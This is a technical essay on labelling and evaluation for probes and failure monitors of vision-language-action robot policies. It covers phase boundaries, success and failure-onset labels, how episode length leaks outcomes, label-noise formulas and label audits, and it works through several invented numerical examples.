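If the simulator rule is correct, the grasp in the invented episode lasts ten frames. An annotator who misplaces each of the three boundaries by two frames mislabels six of the 120 frames, or 5%. But if the annotator starts the grasp two frames late and ends it two frames early, four of its ten frames are mislabelled, or 40%.

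If the annotator errs in the other direction, the grasp label covers 14 frames, four of which belong to reach and transport. A probe that tracked the true phases perfectly would match the labels on 95% of all frames but on only 71% of those labelled "grasp", giving a balanced accuracy of 0.91. With labels this rough, a balanced accuracy in the low 0.90s may be as good as any probe can do, unless the annotator's errors are regular enough for the probe to learn them.

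A study should therefore report at least the accuracy for each phase. A probe that never predicted "grasp" but labelled every other frame correctly would still be right on 92% of the frames in this episode. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes the same problem in surgical systems, where high accuracy over all frames can hide that a network keeps missing a short but important phase.

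Surgical researchers often allow a tolerance around uncertain phase boundaries. *Holistic Surgical Phase Recognition with Hierarchical Input Dependent State Space Models* (2025) describes the usual rule, under which a prediction within 10 seconds of a transition counts as correct if it matches the phase on the other side. This changes little for long phases. A similar tolerance of 5 seconds raised the agreement scores of Lavanchy and colleagues by about one percentage point.

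The tolerance has to be far smaller for a robot's grasp. With a tolerance of two frames on each side of a boundary, errors on four of the ten grasp frames in the example would not count. With five frames on each side, "reach" would count as correct for the first half of the grasp and "transport" for the second half, so the probe that never predicts "grasp" would score 100%. The tolerance should stay well below half the length of the shortest phase.

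Papers also have to report any tolerance used in scoring, along with the score without it. *HTT-Net* (2026) gives scores with and without tolerance for Cholec80, a standard set of 80 gallbladder operations. *Neural Finite-State Machines for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2024) gives only the strict scores, on the grounds that the evaluation code behind earlier tolerant scores has faults.

For monitoring, the transitions may matter more than the frames. *TTDF* (2026) treats each change of phase in an operation as an event. It checks whether the system found the right pair of phases in the right order and at about the right time, and counts false or duplicate events. A phase probe could be scored this way with little extra work. A probe that jumps to a wrong phase for one frame on ten separate occasions mislabels only ten frames out of 120, but reports 20 transitions that never happened.

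Every scoring method depends on the choice of labelling rule, so it makes sense to try two. In simulated episodes, researchers can compute both the simulator labels and the gripper labels, train a probe on each, and score the frames on which the rules agree separately from the others. In the example, the rules agree on 95 frames and disagree on 25. If both probes do well on the 95, the result does not depend on the convention. If each probe also follows its own rule on the 25, the activations support either boundary, and the result would not justify claiming that the policy "has" one of them. It would be more informative if one rule were clearly easier to learn. For example, if no probe could find the start of the descent, that would be a reason to doubt that the policy separates lowering from carrying.

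A result that barely changes under different boundaries is not necessarily robust. Moltisanti and colleagues shifted the boundaries of test clips and measured how well a trained network recognised the actions. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.8% on the dataset with the most consistent labels, but only from 61.2% to 59.6% on the least consistent one. They warn against reading the smaller drop as robustness, because the network had been trained on inconsistent boundaries.

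### Retries, drops and failed episodes

These labelling rules assume that each phase occurs once, in order. The MolmoBot simulator rule counts failed grasps and retries as grasp. If the fingers close on air and the arm backs off, opens the gripper and approaches again, every frame of the second approach is labelled "grasp", although the robot is doing what it did during reach. Drops cause worse errors, because transport begins only after the final close. If a robot lifts the bowl, carries it halfway, drops it and picks it up again, the whole first carry is labelled "grasp", and a probe that correctly predicts "transport" there is marked wrong.

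The researchers mostly avoided these cases. They fitted the MolmoBot phase probe on the successful episodes, which made up 63% of the 530 pick-and-place episodes. The DROID phase labels come from the same single-grasp episodes as the distance labels. This is reasonable for studying how the network arranges the four phases, but the probe's accuracy does not apply to the episodes where a monitor would be most useful. A failed episode may also lack some labels, because a robot that never puts the object on its receptacle never reaches "place" as the rule defines it.

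Surgical phases often don't follow a fixed order. *Artificial intelligence software available for medical devices* divides gallbladder removal into seven phases. Its 115 operations averaged 15.6 transitions between phases, compared with the six expected if each phase occurred once. Many of the extra transitions come from a phase for when the camera is outside the body, but surgeons also redo earlier steps, as *Exploring Segment-level Semantics for Online Phase Recognition from Surgical Videos* (2021) points out. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* therefore lets phases repeat and occur in any order.

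Robot labels can do the same. In RoboQuest's task with unfamiliar containers, most episodes include several failed attempts to open a box, and the subtask labels are fine enough to describe a single attempt. For pick-and-place, a rule could label each frame using only what has happened so far. It would assign "transport" whenever the gripper holds the object clear of its support, and "reach" whenever the gripper is empty and the object is not yet where it belongs. If the robot dropped a bowl, the label would return to "reach", and a probe that only tracks the usual sequence could not follow that change.

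## What does a success label say about a single moment?

A phase label describes, at least roughly, what the robot is doing in one frame, while success is a property of the whole episode. If a robot picks up a bowl, carries it most of the way to the plate and drops it, the episode has failed, but its first hundred frames may look exactly like those of a successful episode. A probe still needs a label for every frame, so researchers have to derive hundreds of labels from one outcome.

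They do this in four main ways, which the table applies to two invented episodes of the same task. The successful episode ends after 120 steps. In the failed one, the robot gets stuck at step 60 and the simulator ends the episode at step 300.

| Label | Success: start | Success: step 60 | Success: end | Failure: start | Failure: step 60 | Failure: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copied to every frame (1 = failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
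| Discounted success | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of the task remaining | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | none | none | none |
| Hand-marked failure onset (1 = failed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### From one outcome to hundreds of labels

The simplest rule labels every frame with the outcome of its episode. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector for VLAs, also called SAFE, on these labels because they require no record of when the failure began. The detector is a small neural network that takes activations from the policy's last layer as input, so it is somewhat more powerful than a linear probe.

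A label copied from the episode's outcome to every frame correctly forecasts how the episode ends, but it poorly describes what is happening in a given frame. Suppose 100 episodes of equal length look identical until halfway, when the robot drops the bowl in 40 of them, and only those 40 fail. A probe that detects every drop is right on all frames in the second half. In the first half, its best prediction is "success", which is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy over all frames is therefore 80%, even though all its errors are on frames where nothing yet shows that the episode will fail.

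A detector that beats such a ceiling has found something in the early frames that predicts failure. On Pi0-FAST, a variant of Pi0 that outputs actions as tokens, *SAFE* reports that its detector flags 40% of the failures in LIBERO after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so there is no mistake to detect. The detector is probably responding to the task or the starting scene, since some tasks and scenes are harder than others. An early warning may be useful to an operator, but it isn't evidence that the policy registers its own errors.

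The discounted target used by Zhang and colleagues treats early frames more cautiously. In a successful episode of T steps, step t gets the label

v_t = 0.99^(T−1−t)

and every step of a failed episode gets 0. The labels for success and failure differ by only 0.30 at the start of the 120-step episode, where the two are hardest to tell apart, and by 1 at the end. The discount of 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead, which suits LIBERO-Goal, where most successes take fewer than 150 steps and no episode exceeds 300.

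But this target mixes success with speed. The label starts at 0.22 for a success that takes 150 steps and would start at 0.05 for one that takes 300, which is closer to the label for a failure than to the label for a quick success. A probe could score well partly by telling fast episodes from slow ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use only successful episodes and label each step with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T. This requires no failed episodes or annotators, but it assumes that the work proceeds at an even pace. If the robot grasps the bowl at step 55 of 120, the label is 0.54. If it first hesitates for 60 steps and then acts the same way, it grasps the bowl at step 115 of 180 and the label is 0.36. Failed episodes have no progress label, so the probe's output on them is an extrapolation that nobody can check against a true value.

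### When did the episode fail?

Marking the moment of failure by hand can give accurate frame labels when the failure has a clear time, as when an object breaks or the robot makes a dangerous movement. The moment is harder to mark when a policy freezes, since it may then recover or stay stuck, or when it misses the same grasp repeatedly until time runs out.

In *SAFE*, annotators watched videos of finished rollouts, in which nobody had intervened, and marked the moment when they would have taken over to prevent a failure. They marked a frozen policy a few seconds after it got stuck, and a repeated grasp after a few tries. If a rollout looked plausible throughout and only ran out of time, they marked its end. The marks therefore show when a person would have intervened, which can be well after the first error. The researchers used them to judge how early the detector raised its alarms, not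 for training.

The annotators left successful rollouts unmarked, although the paper acknowledges that these can also show subtle signs of failure. A robot that misses the bowl twice and gets it on the third try has no failed frames, but if it keeps missing, the label changes to "failed" after a few misses. Two identical misses can get different labels because of what happened afterwards, so even a hand-marked onset depends partly on the final outcome. Marking trouble and recovery in successful episodes too would reduce this dependence.

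Once researchers have an onset, they still have to decide which frames around it to use. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares four rules. The table applies them to a failed episode of 300 frames with its onset at frame 150. Two of the rules also need a window before the onset, which is 30 frames here. Frames from successful episodes count as "fine" under all four.

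| Rule | Frames labelled "failure" | Frames labelled "fine" | Frames left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 1–300 | none | none |
| Post-onset | 121–300 | 1–120 | none |
| Onset | 121–150 | 1–120 | 151–300 |
| Pre-onset | 1–150 | none | 151–300 |

They argue for the pre-onset rule because a probe trained on frames from after a failure learns what failed episodes look like, while a monitor has to recognise episodes that are about to fail. They leave the later frames out rather than label them "fine", because those frames already show a failure. On unseen tasks, their probe improves early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. The probe is a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters, so this result is about monitoring and is little evidence of what a linear probe could find. The pre-onset rule is still a form of copying, and the same ceiling applies on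 frames where nothing has gone wrong yet.

*FailPatch* (2026) takes both classes from the same failed rollouts. Its linear probe separates frames before the onset from those at and after it, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the hidden states that produce the actions. Since every episode in this data fails, the probe cannot succeed by recognising tasks or scenes that usually lead to failure. But the "failed" frames always come later in their episode than the other frames. In three invented episodes of 300 steps, with onsets at steps 100, 150 and 200, ranking the frames by step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.96. The probe's 0.83 is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC that step number gives on the real episodes.

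Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, reject the onset label. Their policies may retry a failed subtask, and they call any single point of failure in that setting "fundamentally arbitrary". The only label their measure of timeliness needs is the episode's outcome. It averages the time of the first alarm across failed episodes, as a fraction of each episode, counting a missed failure as 1, and weighs that average against the precision of the alarms. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but it does not supply frame labels for training a probe.

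### What counts as success?

The outcome is less certain than a yes-or-no label suggests. LIBERO stops the episode as soon as its rule for success holds, so the label doesn't show whether the bowl would have stayed on the plate. An episode counts as a failure if it reaches the time limit before meeting that rule.

The time limit alone can therefore determine the label. A robot that would put the bowl down at step 310 fails under a 300-step limit but succeeds under a longer one. *SAFE* reports that its annotators saw nothing wrong in some rollouts until the last moment, and suggests that the policy was probably on the right track. Copying the outcome to every frame of such an episode labels 300 frames of acceptable behaviour as failure.

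On real robots, a person usually decides whether an episode succeeded. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,718 real-robot episodes, made up of 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 rollouts of seven policies on 12 tasks. One operator labelled each rollout "successful" for a clean result, "suboptimal" if the robot reached the goal with a poor finish, or "failure" if it did not reach the goal. There were 724 successes, 106 suboptimal rollouts and 2,288 failures.

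Only 3.4% of the rollouts are labeled suboptimal, but they all come from four tasks. In the tool-insertion task, 54 of 300 rollouts were successful and 43 were suboptimal, so the success rate is 18% if suboptimal rollouts count as failures and 32% if they count as successes. The release also includes a reward signal that is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 everywhere else. Anyone who uses it as the label is counting suboptimal rollouts as failures, perhaps without realizing it. A study could train a probe without the suboptimal rollouts and then test how it scores them. If their scores fall between those of successes and failures, the probe may be responding to quality as well as completion.

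A single outcome label also discards partial progress. A robot that carries a tool to its slot but fails to insert it gets the same label as one that never moves. In some tasks, every rollout has the same outcome. None of the 270 rollouts of the cable-clipping task succeeded, so a probe cannot learn to distinguish success from failure using that task alone.

### How episode length gives the outcome away

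In LIBERO, successful episodes end early and failed ones run to the time limit. Selvaraj and colleagues used no fixed time limit, but their data has the same imbalance because successful and suboptimal rollouts end at completion, while failures continue until the operator stops them. They warn that episode length and any idle motion at the end leak the label. A detector can then do well by measuring time.

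The effect is easy to see in the score that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, where μ is the average length of a successful run:

s_t = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule. To score a whole episode, the researchers take the highest value that s_t reaches.

Now replace the probe with a constant c that ignores the activations. The score becomes c − 1 + t/μ, which rises by 1/μ at every step. Its maximum comes at the end of the episode and equals

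c − 1 + T/μ

With c = 0.5 and μ = 120, a 120-step success scores 0.5 and a 300-step failure scores 2.0. Changing c shifts both scores equally, so the failure always scores 1.5 higher. If successes varied between 90 and 150 steps, their scores would range from 0.25 to 0.75, still below 2.0. The AUROC would be 1.0 without any contribution from the policy's activations.

A probe that predicts progress correctly gets the same AUROC. In the successful episode, its predictions match the schedule, so the score stays at 0. In the failed episode, its prediction stays at 0.5 after the robot gets stuck, while the scheduled progress keeps increasing.

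| Prediction | Success, 120 steps | Failure, 300 steps | Same failure, first 120 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct progress | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Only the last column distinguishes the constant from the correct probe. Over the first 120 steps, the constant gives success and failure the same score, while the correct probe still gives them different scores.

Scoring individual frames does not solve the problem, because if every frame after the onset counts as failed, most failed frames come late. In the two invented episodes, ranking the frames by step number gives an AUROC of about 0.96. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla summarise each episode of Pi0.5 on LIBERO in a single row of features. This avoids the need for frame labels, but a summary can still carry the episode's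 length. They also trained probes on random labels and found that meaningful labels mattered for the signal. This is some evidence against a pure length effect, since both kinds of probe would have used summaries of the same episodes.

### The progress-probe results

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their probe on 300 successful trajectories, 50 for each of six tasks in VLABench, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. They tested it on 600 rollouts, half of them failures, and marked by hand where each failure began. The probe's AUROC was 0.909 for whole episodes, as mentioned earlier, but 0.788 for individual states. In the same test, SAFE's simpler version, which also trained on 300 failed trajectories, reached 0.930 for episodes and 0.894 for states.

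The lower state score is partly a consequence of the method. A robot that has just got stuck is not yet behind schedule, and its lag grows only as time passes, so the monitor gives normal scores to the first frames after the onset. For the same reason, the monitor cannot raise an alarm early. If the probe never predicts more than 1, the lag at step t is at most t/μ, however badly the episode has begun. With the threshold set so that 5% of successes trigger a false alarm, the monitor had detected none of the failures after a quarter of the episode, 19% after half and 64% by the end.

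The paper does not report equalising the lengths of successful and failed rollouts, and it has no clock baseline. It also does not report how long each kind of rollout lasted, so the size of the effect is unknown. The score makes most sense if successful rollouts stop at completion. If they continued past that point, the schedule would fall below zero and a finished task would start to look late.

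One comparison in the paper suggests that elapsed time does not explain all of the monitor's performance. The researchers trained progress probes on the activations of four models and used each probe for monitoring in the same way. The AUROC was 0.93 for Pi0.5, 0.88 for PaliGemma (the vision-language model on which Pi0.5 is built), 0.81 for a fine-tuned version of Robometer, and 0.61 for the original Robometer. All four monitors subtract the same schedule, so if the failures had been far longer than the successes, even the worst monitor should have scored close to 1, as the constant does in the example. This makes an extreme length difference unlikely, but a moderate one could still account for part of the 0.909.

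On a real robot arm, the researchers trained on 360 demonstrations of six tasks and tested on 20 rollouts per task, ten successful and ten failed. They report an average state AUROC of 0.78, but the six per-task figures in the same table average 0.72. Several other monitors show a similar mismatch, so the "average" column may be something else, such as a score over all frames pooled together. Pouring coffee beans scores 0.26 in that table but 0.84 in a test where the probe was trained on other tasks, and these results are too inconsistent to support any conclusion. The other five tasks range from 0.66 to 0.92. With ten failures per task, a difference of 0.1 between two monitors on one task is little evidence that one is better.

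The monitor can still be useful to an operator, since a robot still working at step 250 on a task that normally takes 120 steps probably needs help. But the AUROC is weak evidence about the policy's activations if elapsed time alone could account for part of it.

### Taking length out of the score

*SAFE* points out that in LIBERO a detector with the score s_t = t would be perfect. For its main comparison, it therefore cuts every rollout to the length of the shortest one in the same task, so that detector gives every rollout within a task the same score. This correction is especially important for the simpler version of *SAFE*'s own detector, because its score is a running total that can only rise. After the cut, this version reaches an AUROC of 0.73 on OpenVLA and 0.90 on Pi0-FAST for new rollouts of tasks it was trained on.

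Cutting every rollout to the length of the shortest one can remove the failure itself. If the fastest success takes 90 steps and a robot drops the bowl at step 200, the detector has to forecast the drop from 90 uneventful steps. An alternative is to cut each failed episode to the length of a randomly chosen success from the same task. A detector that used only elapsed time would then score about 0.5 within each task, and more of the failures would remain in the data. Studies that do this should also report how many failed episodes were cut before the failure began.

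Another option is to run every rollout for the same time, whatever happens. In SAFE's other simulated benchmark, SimplerEnv, and on its real robot, all rollouts of a task have equal length. The real-robot data also has 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so a detector that tracked only elapsed time would score exactly 0.5 even with all tasks pooled. SAFE's detector scored 0.87 on tasks it had been trained on, which length cannot explain. However, successful rollouts then include frames from after the task is done. *SAFE* notes that in two successful examples the failure score stops rising once the robot has completed the task. Some of the 0.87 may therefore come from recognising a finished task rather than detecting a developing failure.

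Scoring at fixed times avoids this. Researchers can compute the AUROC at steps 30, 60, 90 and so on, using only the episodes still running at each step. They should also report how many successes remain each time, because the late scores depend on a few slow successes. After the last success ends, there is nothing to compare the failures with.

SAFE's alarm threshold applies the same idea during operation. It varies with time and follows the scores of successful rollouts, so a score that only tracked elapsed time would not cross it while successful rollouts were still running. Seligmann and colleagues avoid such thresholds because their episodes vary too much in length. But with a fixed threshold, a score that only tracks elapsed time could still do well on their timeliness measure. In the invented example, an alarm just after step 120 would catch the failure 40% of the way through and never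 go off during a success.

Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the marked onset. If a robot gets stuck at step 60, a clock has to raise its alarm by then, which would also stop every successful episode. The rule works less well for late failures, because a clock's alarm can come after most successes have finished and still be in time.

The progress score also has a simple fix, which is to stop the schedule at zero. At present, the expected fraction of the task remaining falls to −1.5 by step 300, which is meaningless. With the fix, the constant prediction would score 0.5 on both invented episodes, and the correct probe would still score 0 on the success and 0.5 on the failure. Successes shorter than average would keep a small advantage.

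Every study should evaluate a clock, a baseline that tracks only elapsed time, in the same way as its probe. For a progress monitor, replacing the probe's output with its average and keeping everything else the same gives this baseline. For a classifier, the baseline is a model trained on the step number alone. Neither needs activations, and how much the probe outperforms the clock is more informative than the probe's score.

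A time baseline needs to use the actual step number. Zhang and colleagues include two time baselines, t/T and (T−t)/T, and both reach an R-squared of only 0.03. The two are equivalent for a linear probe because each is 1 minus the other. Both also divide by the episode's own length, which removes the difference in length that helps identify failures. With equal numbers of the two invented episodes, a linear fit to t/T gives an R-squared of 0.04, while a linear fit to the step number gives 0.13. The best possible prediction from the step number gives 0.33, because it can safely predict zero after step 120. Even 0.33 is far below the 0.74 that their Pi0.5 probe reaches, and their comparison of frames from the same task and time step more directly rules out elapsed time as the explanation.

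## How much label error can a probe result tolerate?

Every method of labelling objects, phases and success gets some frames wrong, and a probe's test score measures agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones. If researchers check a sample of labels and find 8% wrong, they can work out what a perfect probe would score and how far apart two probes' scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

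### Random errors

Let a be the share of frames on which the probe is right about the world, and e the share on which the label is wrong. With a yes-or-no label, the probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.08, this gives 0.874 + 0.004 = 0.878. A perfect probe would score 0.92. Solving for a recovers the true accuracy from the observed one:

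a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the same relation in terms of error rates. Random label errors therefore don't change which of two classifiers scores better on average, but they shrink the gap between them by a factor of 1 − 2e. At 8% label error, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.2 points. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend the limit of 1 − e to any number of classes, as long as errors depend only on the true class and the correct label is always the most likely one.

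The formula multiplies the two error rates, so it assumes the probe is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabelled frame than on any other. This is often false, since probes and labelling rules tend to fail on the same difficult frames, such as those near a phase boundary. Without this assumption, an observed accuracy of 0.878 with 8% label error means only that the true accuracy is between 0.798 (if the probe repeats every label error) and 0.958 (if it is right on every mislabelled frame).

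### When the probe learns the mistake

Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames. The robot holds the bowl in 400 of them, has closed its fingers just beside the bowl in 80, and has its fingers open in the other 520. A rule that counts any closed gripper near the bowl as a grasp mislabels the 80 near-misses, so the error rate is again 8%.

| What the probe detects | Agreement with the labels | Correct about the grasp | Correct on near-misses |
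|---|---|---|---|
| Closed fingers | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| The grasp itself | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Anyone who chose between these probes by test accuracy would choose the wrong one. Training also favors the wrong probe, because the near-misses in the training data are also labeled "grasp". Holding out episodes or tasks does not help if the same rule labels both the training and test data.

An audit can sometimes expose the problem, because a probe should not score much above 1 − e unless it reproduces the label errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of when telephone speakers have finished their turn, interprets its estimated limit of 97.1% this way. But a score below the limit doesn't rule out the problem, because a probe that detected closed fingers and made a few other mistakes could score 0.90 here.

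Robot benchmarks contain errors of this kind. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success rules for 142 tasks from three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects in 49 of the tasks. Forty of the defects make a rule accept incomplete work, and 21 make it reject valid work. Many rules in RoboTwin 2.0 check the commanded gripper opening instead of the fingers' actual state. One rule counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand when the robot issued the command to open the gripper, although the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above the stand.

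Song and colleagues repaired the success rules and rescored the same episodes. For Pi0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, the repair changed 5.6% of verdicts, reversing 10.2% of recorded successes but only 1.6% of recorded failures. On the bell-clicking task, Pi0.5 lost every success because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. X-VLA's success rate on that task fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. A success probe trained on the original labels for Pi0.5's bell episodes would therefore learn from "successes" that were all failures, even though the average error rate looks tolerable. Song and colleagues cite a manual audit that found 22 bugs in LIBERO, VLABench and other benchmarks, but they did not audit LIBERO themselves.

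Image classification had the same problem earlier. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and found that the errors were mainly systematic. They ranked 34 networks on only the ImageNet photographs whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable, because no prediction can match both the old and the new label of a photograph. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking over the whole test set, so the errors were too few to matter there. However, the best-scoring networks had also learned the most label errors.

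### Errors in training labels

Random errors do much less damage if they affect only the training labels. In linear discriminant analysis, which MolmoBot's contact probe uses, random flips mix the two classes. This moves their average activations closer together but doesn't change the direction between them, so the probe still finds that direction if it has enough data. In a bound that Diochnos gives for a simple learning method, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate. Compared with error-free labels, that is about 1.4 times as many examples at 8% error and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

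Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how label errors affect a text classifier by corrupting some of its 2,818 training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. Random errors in 10% of the training labels had no detectable effect on accuracy, while errors in 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. When they replaced 20% of the labels with the option that the classifier most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. They ran each condition once and retrained a whole network, so the exact figures won't carry over to linear probes. Systematic errors will probably still do more harm than random ones, because they don't average out.

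More training data cannot raise the limit set by errors in the test labels. Correct test labels also reveal systematic errors in the training labels. With them, the closed-finger probe in the example would drop from 100% to 92% and fail on every near-miss. Researchers who can clean only one set should therefore clean the test set, as Northcutt and colleagues also recommend.

### Continuous labels

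For a distance or a position, measurement noise limits R-squared. If the true value has variance V and the label adds independent noise with variance σ², then

observed R² = true R² × V / (V + σ²)

Suppose a target's position varies across scenes with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the labels have errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A perfect probe would reach an R-squared of 100/109, or 0.92. If the position varies by only 5 cm within a scene, the same label error limits the within-scene R-squared to 25/34, or 0.74.

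Label error matters when researchers remove variation between scenes. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the R-squared for target position fell after that step. Label noise cannot explain the drop because the simulator's positions are exact. It could explain a similar drop on DROID, where the labels use the grasp location as the target position.

When several annotators label the same data, their agreement can be used to estimate the highest R-squared a probe could reach. The intraclass correlation between annotators estimates V / (V + σ²), where V is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the annotators' errors. Annotators of robot demonstrations reached 0.82 for segment timing, so a perfect probe would have an R-squared of about 0.82 against one annotator's labels. This holds only if the annotators' errors are independent. If they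 all mark the grasp half a second late, their correlation can be perfect and a probe will learn the delay.

### How to audit the labels

An audit should draw episodes at random first and then frames within them, because one faulty episode, such as a MolmoBot rerun with the old target label, can contain hundreds of wrong labels. It should also oversample frames near phase boundaries and rare events such as slips, then weight each group by its true share of the data when estimating overall accuracy. *TamilEOT* found that 99.3% of labels were correct where its two sources of evidence agreed (62.3% of the test set) and 93.5% where they disagreed (37.7%). The weighted estimate is therefore 97.1%, whereas a simple average would have given 96.4%. It is based on 197 clips judged by one listener, who was wrong about three of them.

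Two people should label each sampled frame independently, using a written definition, without seeing the existing label or the probe's output. A vision-language model is a poor substitute for a person here. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Running an automatic labeller several times measures its consistency rather than its accuracy, because the model can repeat the same mistake. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that three runs on the same robot video agreed fully on 87.4% of fields.

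Checking only the frames on which the probe and the label disagree finds errors quickly, but it can't find near-misses that both wrongly mark as grasps. Northcutt and colleagues first checked only the ImageNet labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, and estimated that 6% of the labels in the whole set were wrong. When experts also reviewed a random sample of unflagged photographs, they found errors in 16% of them, which raised the estimate to about 20%.

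An audit also has to count errors in the same unit as the probe's score. *ProcVLM* (2026) checked automatic subtask labels for 55,864 DROID trajectories and passed only 33.44%, but it rejected a whole trajectory for a single wrong description or one boundary more than a second off. If each trajectory had ten independent checks, each with a 90% chance of passing, about 35% of trajectories would pass. So the low pass rate is compatible with a fairly modest error rate per label.

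Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty about the label error rate. If n independent checks find no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a rule that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials with more than 30 participants. Zero errors in 100 checks allows an error rate of about 3%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 checks. Frames from the same episode are not independent, so 100 frames from five episodes don't count as 100 checks. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reviewed 50 segments of robot data and confirmed the object label in 48. The observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

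### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two annotators who both answer "not held" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of frames on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept the same overall proportion of answers but assigned them at random. The table shows an invented audit of 200 frames.

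| | Annotator B: held | Annotator B: not held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: held | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Annotator A: not held | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

They agree on 184 frames, so p_o = 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.635, which gives κ = 0.285/0.365 = 0.78.

Kappa also depends on how common each class is (Aghajani and Asgarian, 2019, *Using a new interrater reliability method*). Suppose both annotators label the same four frames "held", each labels eight more "held" that the other labels "not held", and both label the remaining 180 "not held". They agree on 92% of frames, but κ falls to 0.29. A study should print the whole table, since neither number alone shows that the annotators disagree on 16 of the 20 frames that at least one of them labels "held".

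A single kappa also may not show which part of a label is unreliable. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently reviewed each of 914 robot video clips generated by world models. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a clip contained a failure, but the time spans they marked for physically implausible events overlapped by only 0.53 on average. These labels would therefore be more reliable for a probe of whether a failure occurred than for one of when it occurred.

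Two annotators who share a mistaken idea of what counts as a grasp can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so agreement does not establish label accuracy. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, disagreement on 8% of frames implies that each is wrong on about 4%. A study should use as e the share of existing labels that differ from the annotators' final decision after they discuss their disagreements, and should report it separately for each class.

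### Differences between layers

Papers often compare probes on different layers and interpret accuracy gaps of a few points. Suppose a probe on layer 20 scores 90% and one on layer 10 scores 88% on the same 1,000 frames. The labelling rule marked 60 near-misses as grasps, and an audit finds no other errors.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 940 correctly labelled frames | 860 | 860 |
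| Near-misses called "grasp" | 20 | 40 |
| Near-misses called "no grasp" | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy against the original labels | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy against the corrected labels | 90% | 88% |

Layer 20 scored higher only because it repeated the label errors more often, and correcting the labels reverses the ranking. The errors are all in the "grasp" labels, which the overall error rate of 6% doesn't show. If 200 of the frames show real grasps, the rule labels 260 as grasps, and 23% of those labels are wrong, while every "no grasp" label is right.

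The difference in accuracy between the two probes depends only on the frames where they give different answers. Correcting the label of one such frame makes one probe's answer wrong and the other's right, so the difference in their number of correct answers changes by two. Label errors can therefore change the difference in accuracy by at most 2e, where e is the fraction of frames with wrong labels, however the errors are distributed. A cautious study would use the upper limit from its audit as e. Balanced accuracy needs the same calculation with each class weighted separately, because a few errors in a rare class can change it much more.

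A difference in accuracy is safe from label error if it is more than twice the highest error rate consistent with the audit. After 100 independent checks without an error, the difference must exceed about six points. MolmoBot's contact probe beats a constant guess by 26 points, which would hold at any label error rate below 13%. A two-point difference between layers would need an error rate below 1%, which takes at least 300 checks without an error to establish. For a difference that small, it is usually less work to have annotators relabel the frames on which the two probes disagree and then recompute the difference.

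## Why are frames from the same episode not independent data?

Consecutive frames of a robot episode show almost the same scene and produce almost the same activations, so a large number of frames can contain little independent data. One set of two-armed robot recordings in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) has 127,500 frames, but they come from only 85 episodes, with 20 milliseconds between frames. If frames from one episode end up in both the training and the test data, a probe's score is too high. Even if they don't, an error bar that counts every frame as a separate observation is too narrow.

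### When the probe recognises the episode

Suppose a researcher records 50 episodes of 100 frames each, tosses a coin to label each episode a success or a failure, and gives every frame its episode's label. The labels have nothing to do with what the robot did, so no probe can predict them better than chance on new episodes.

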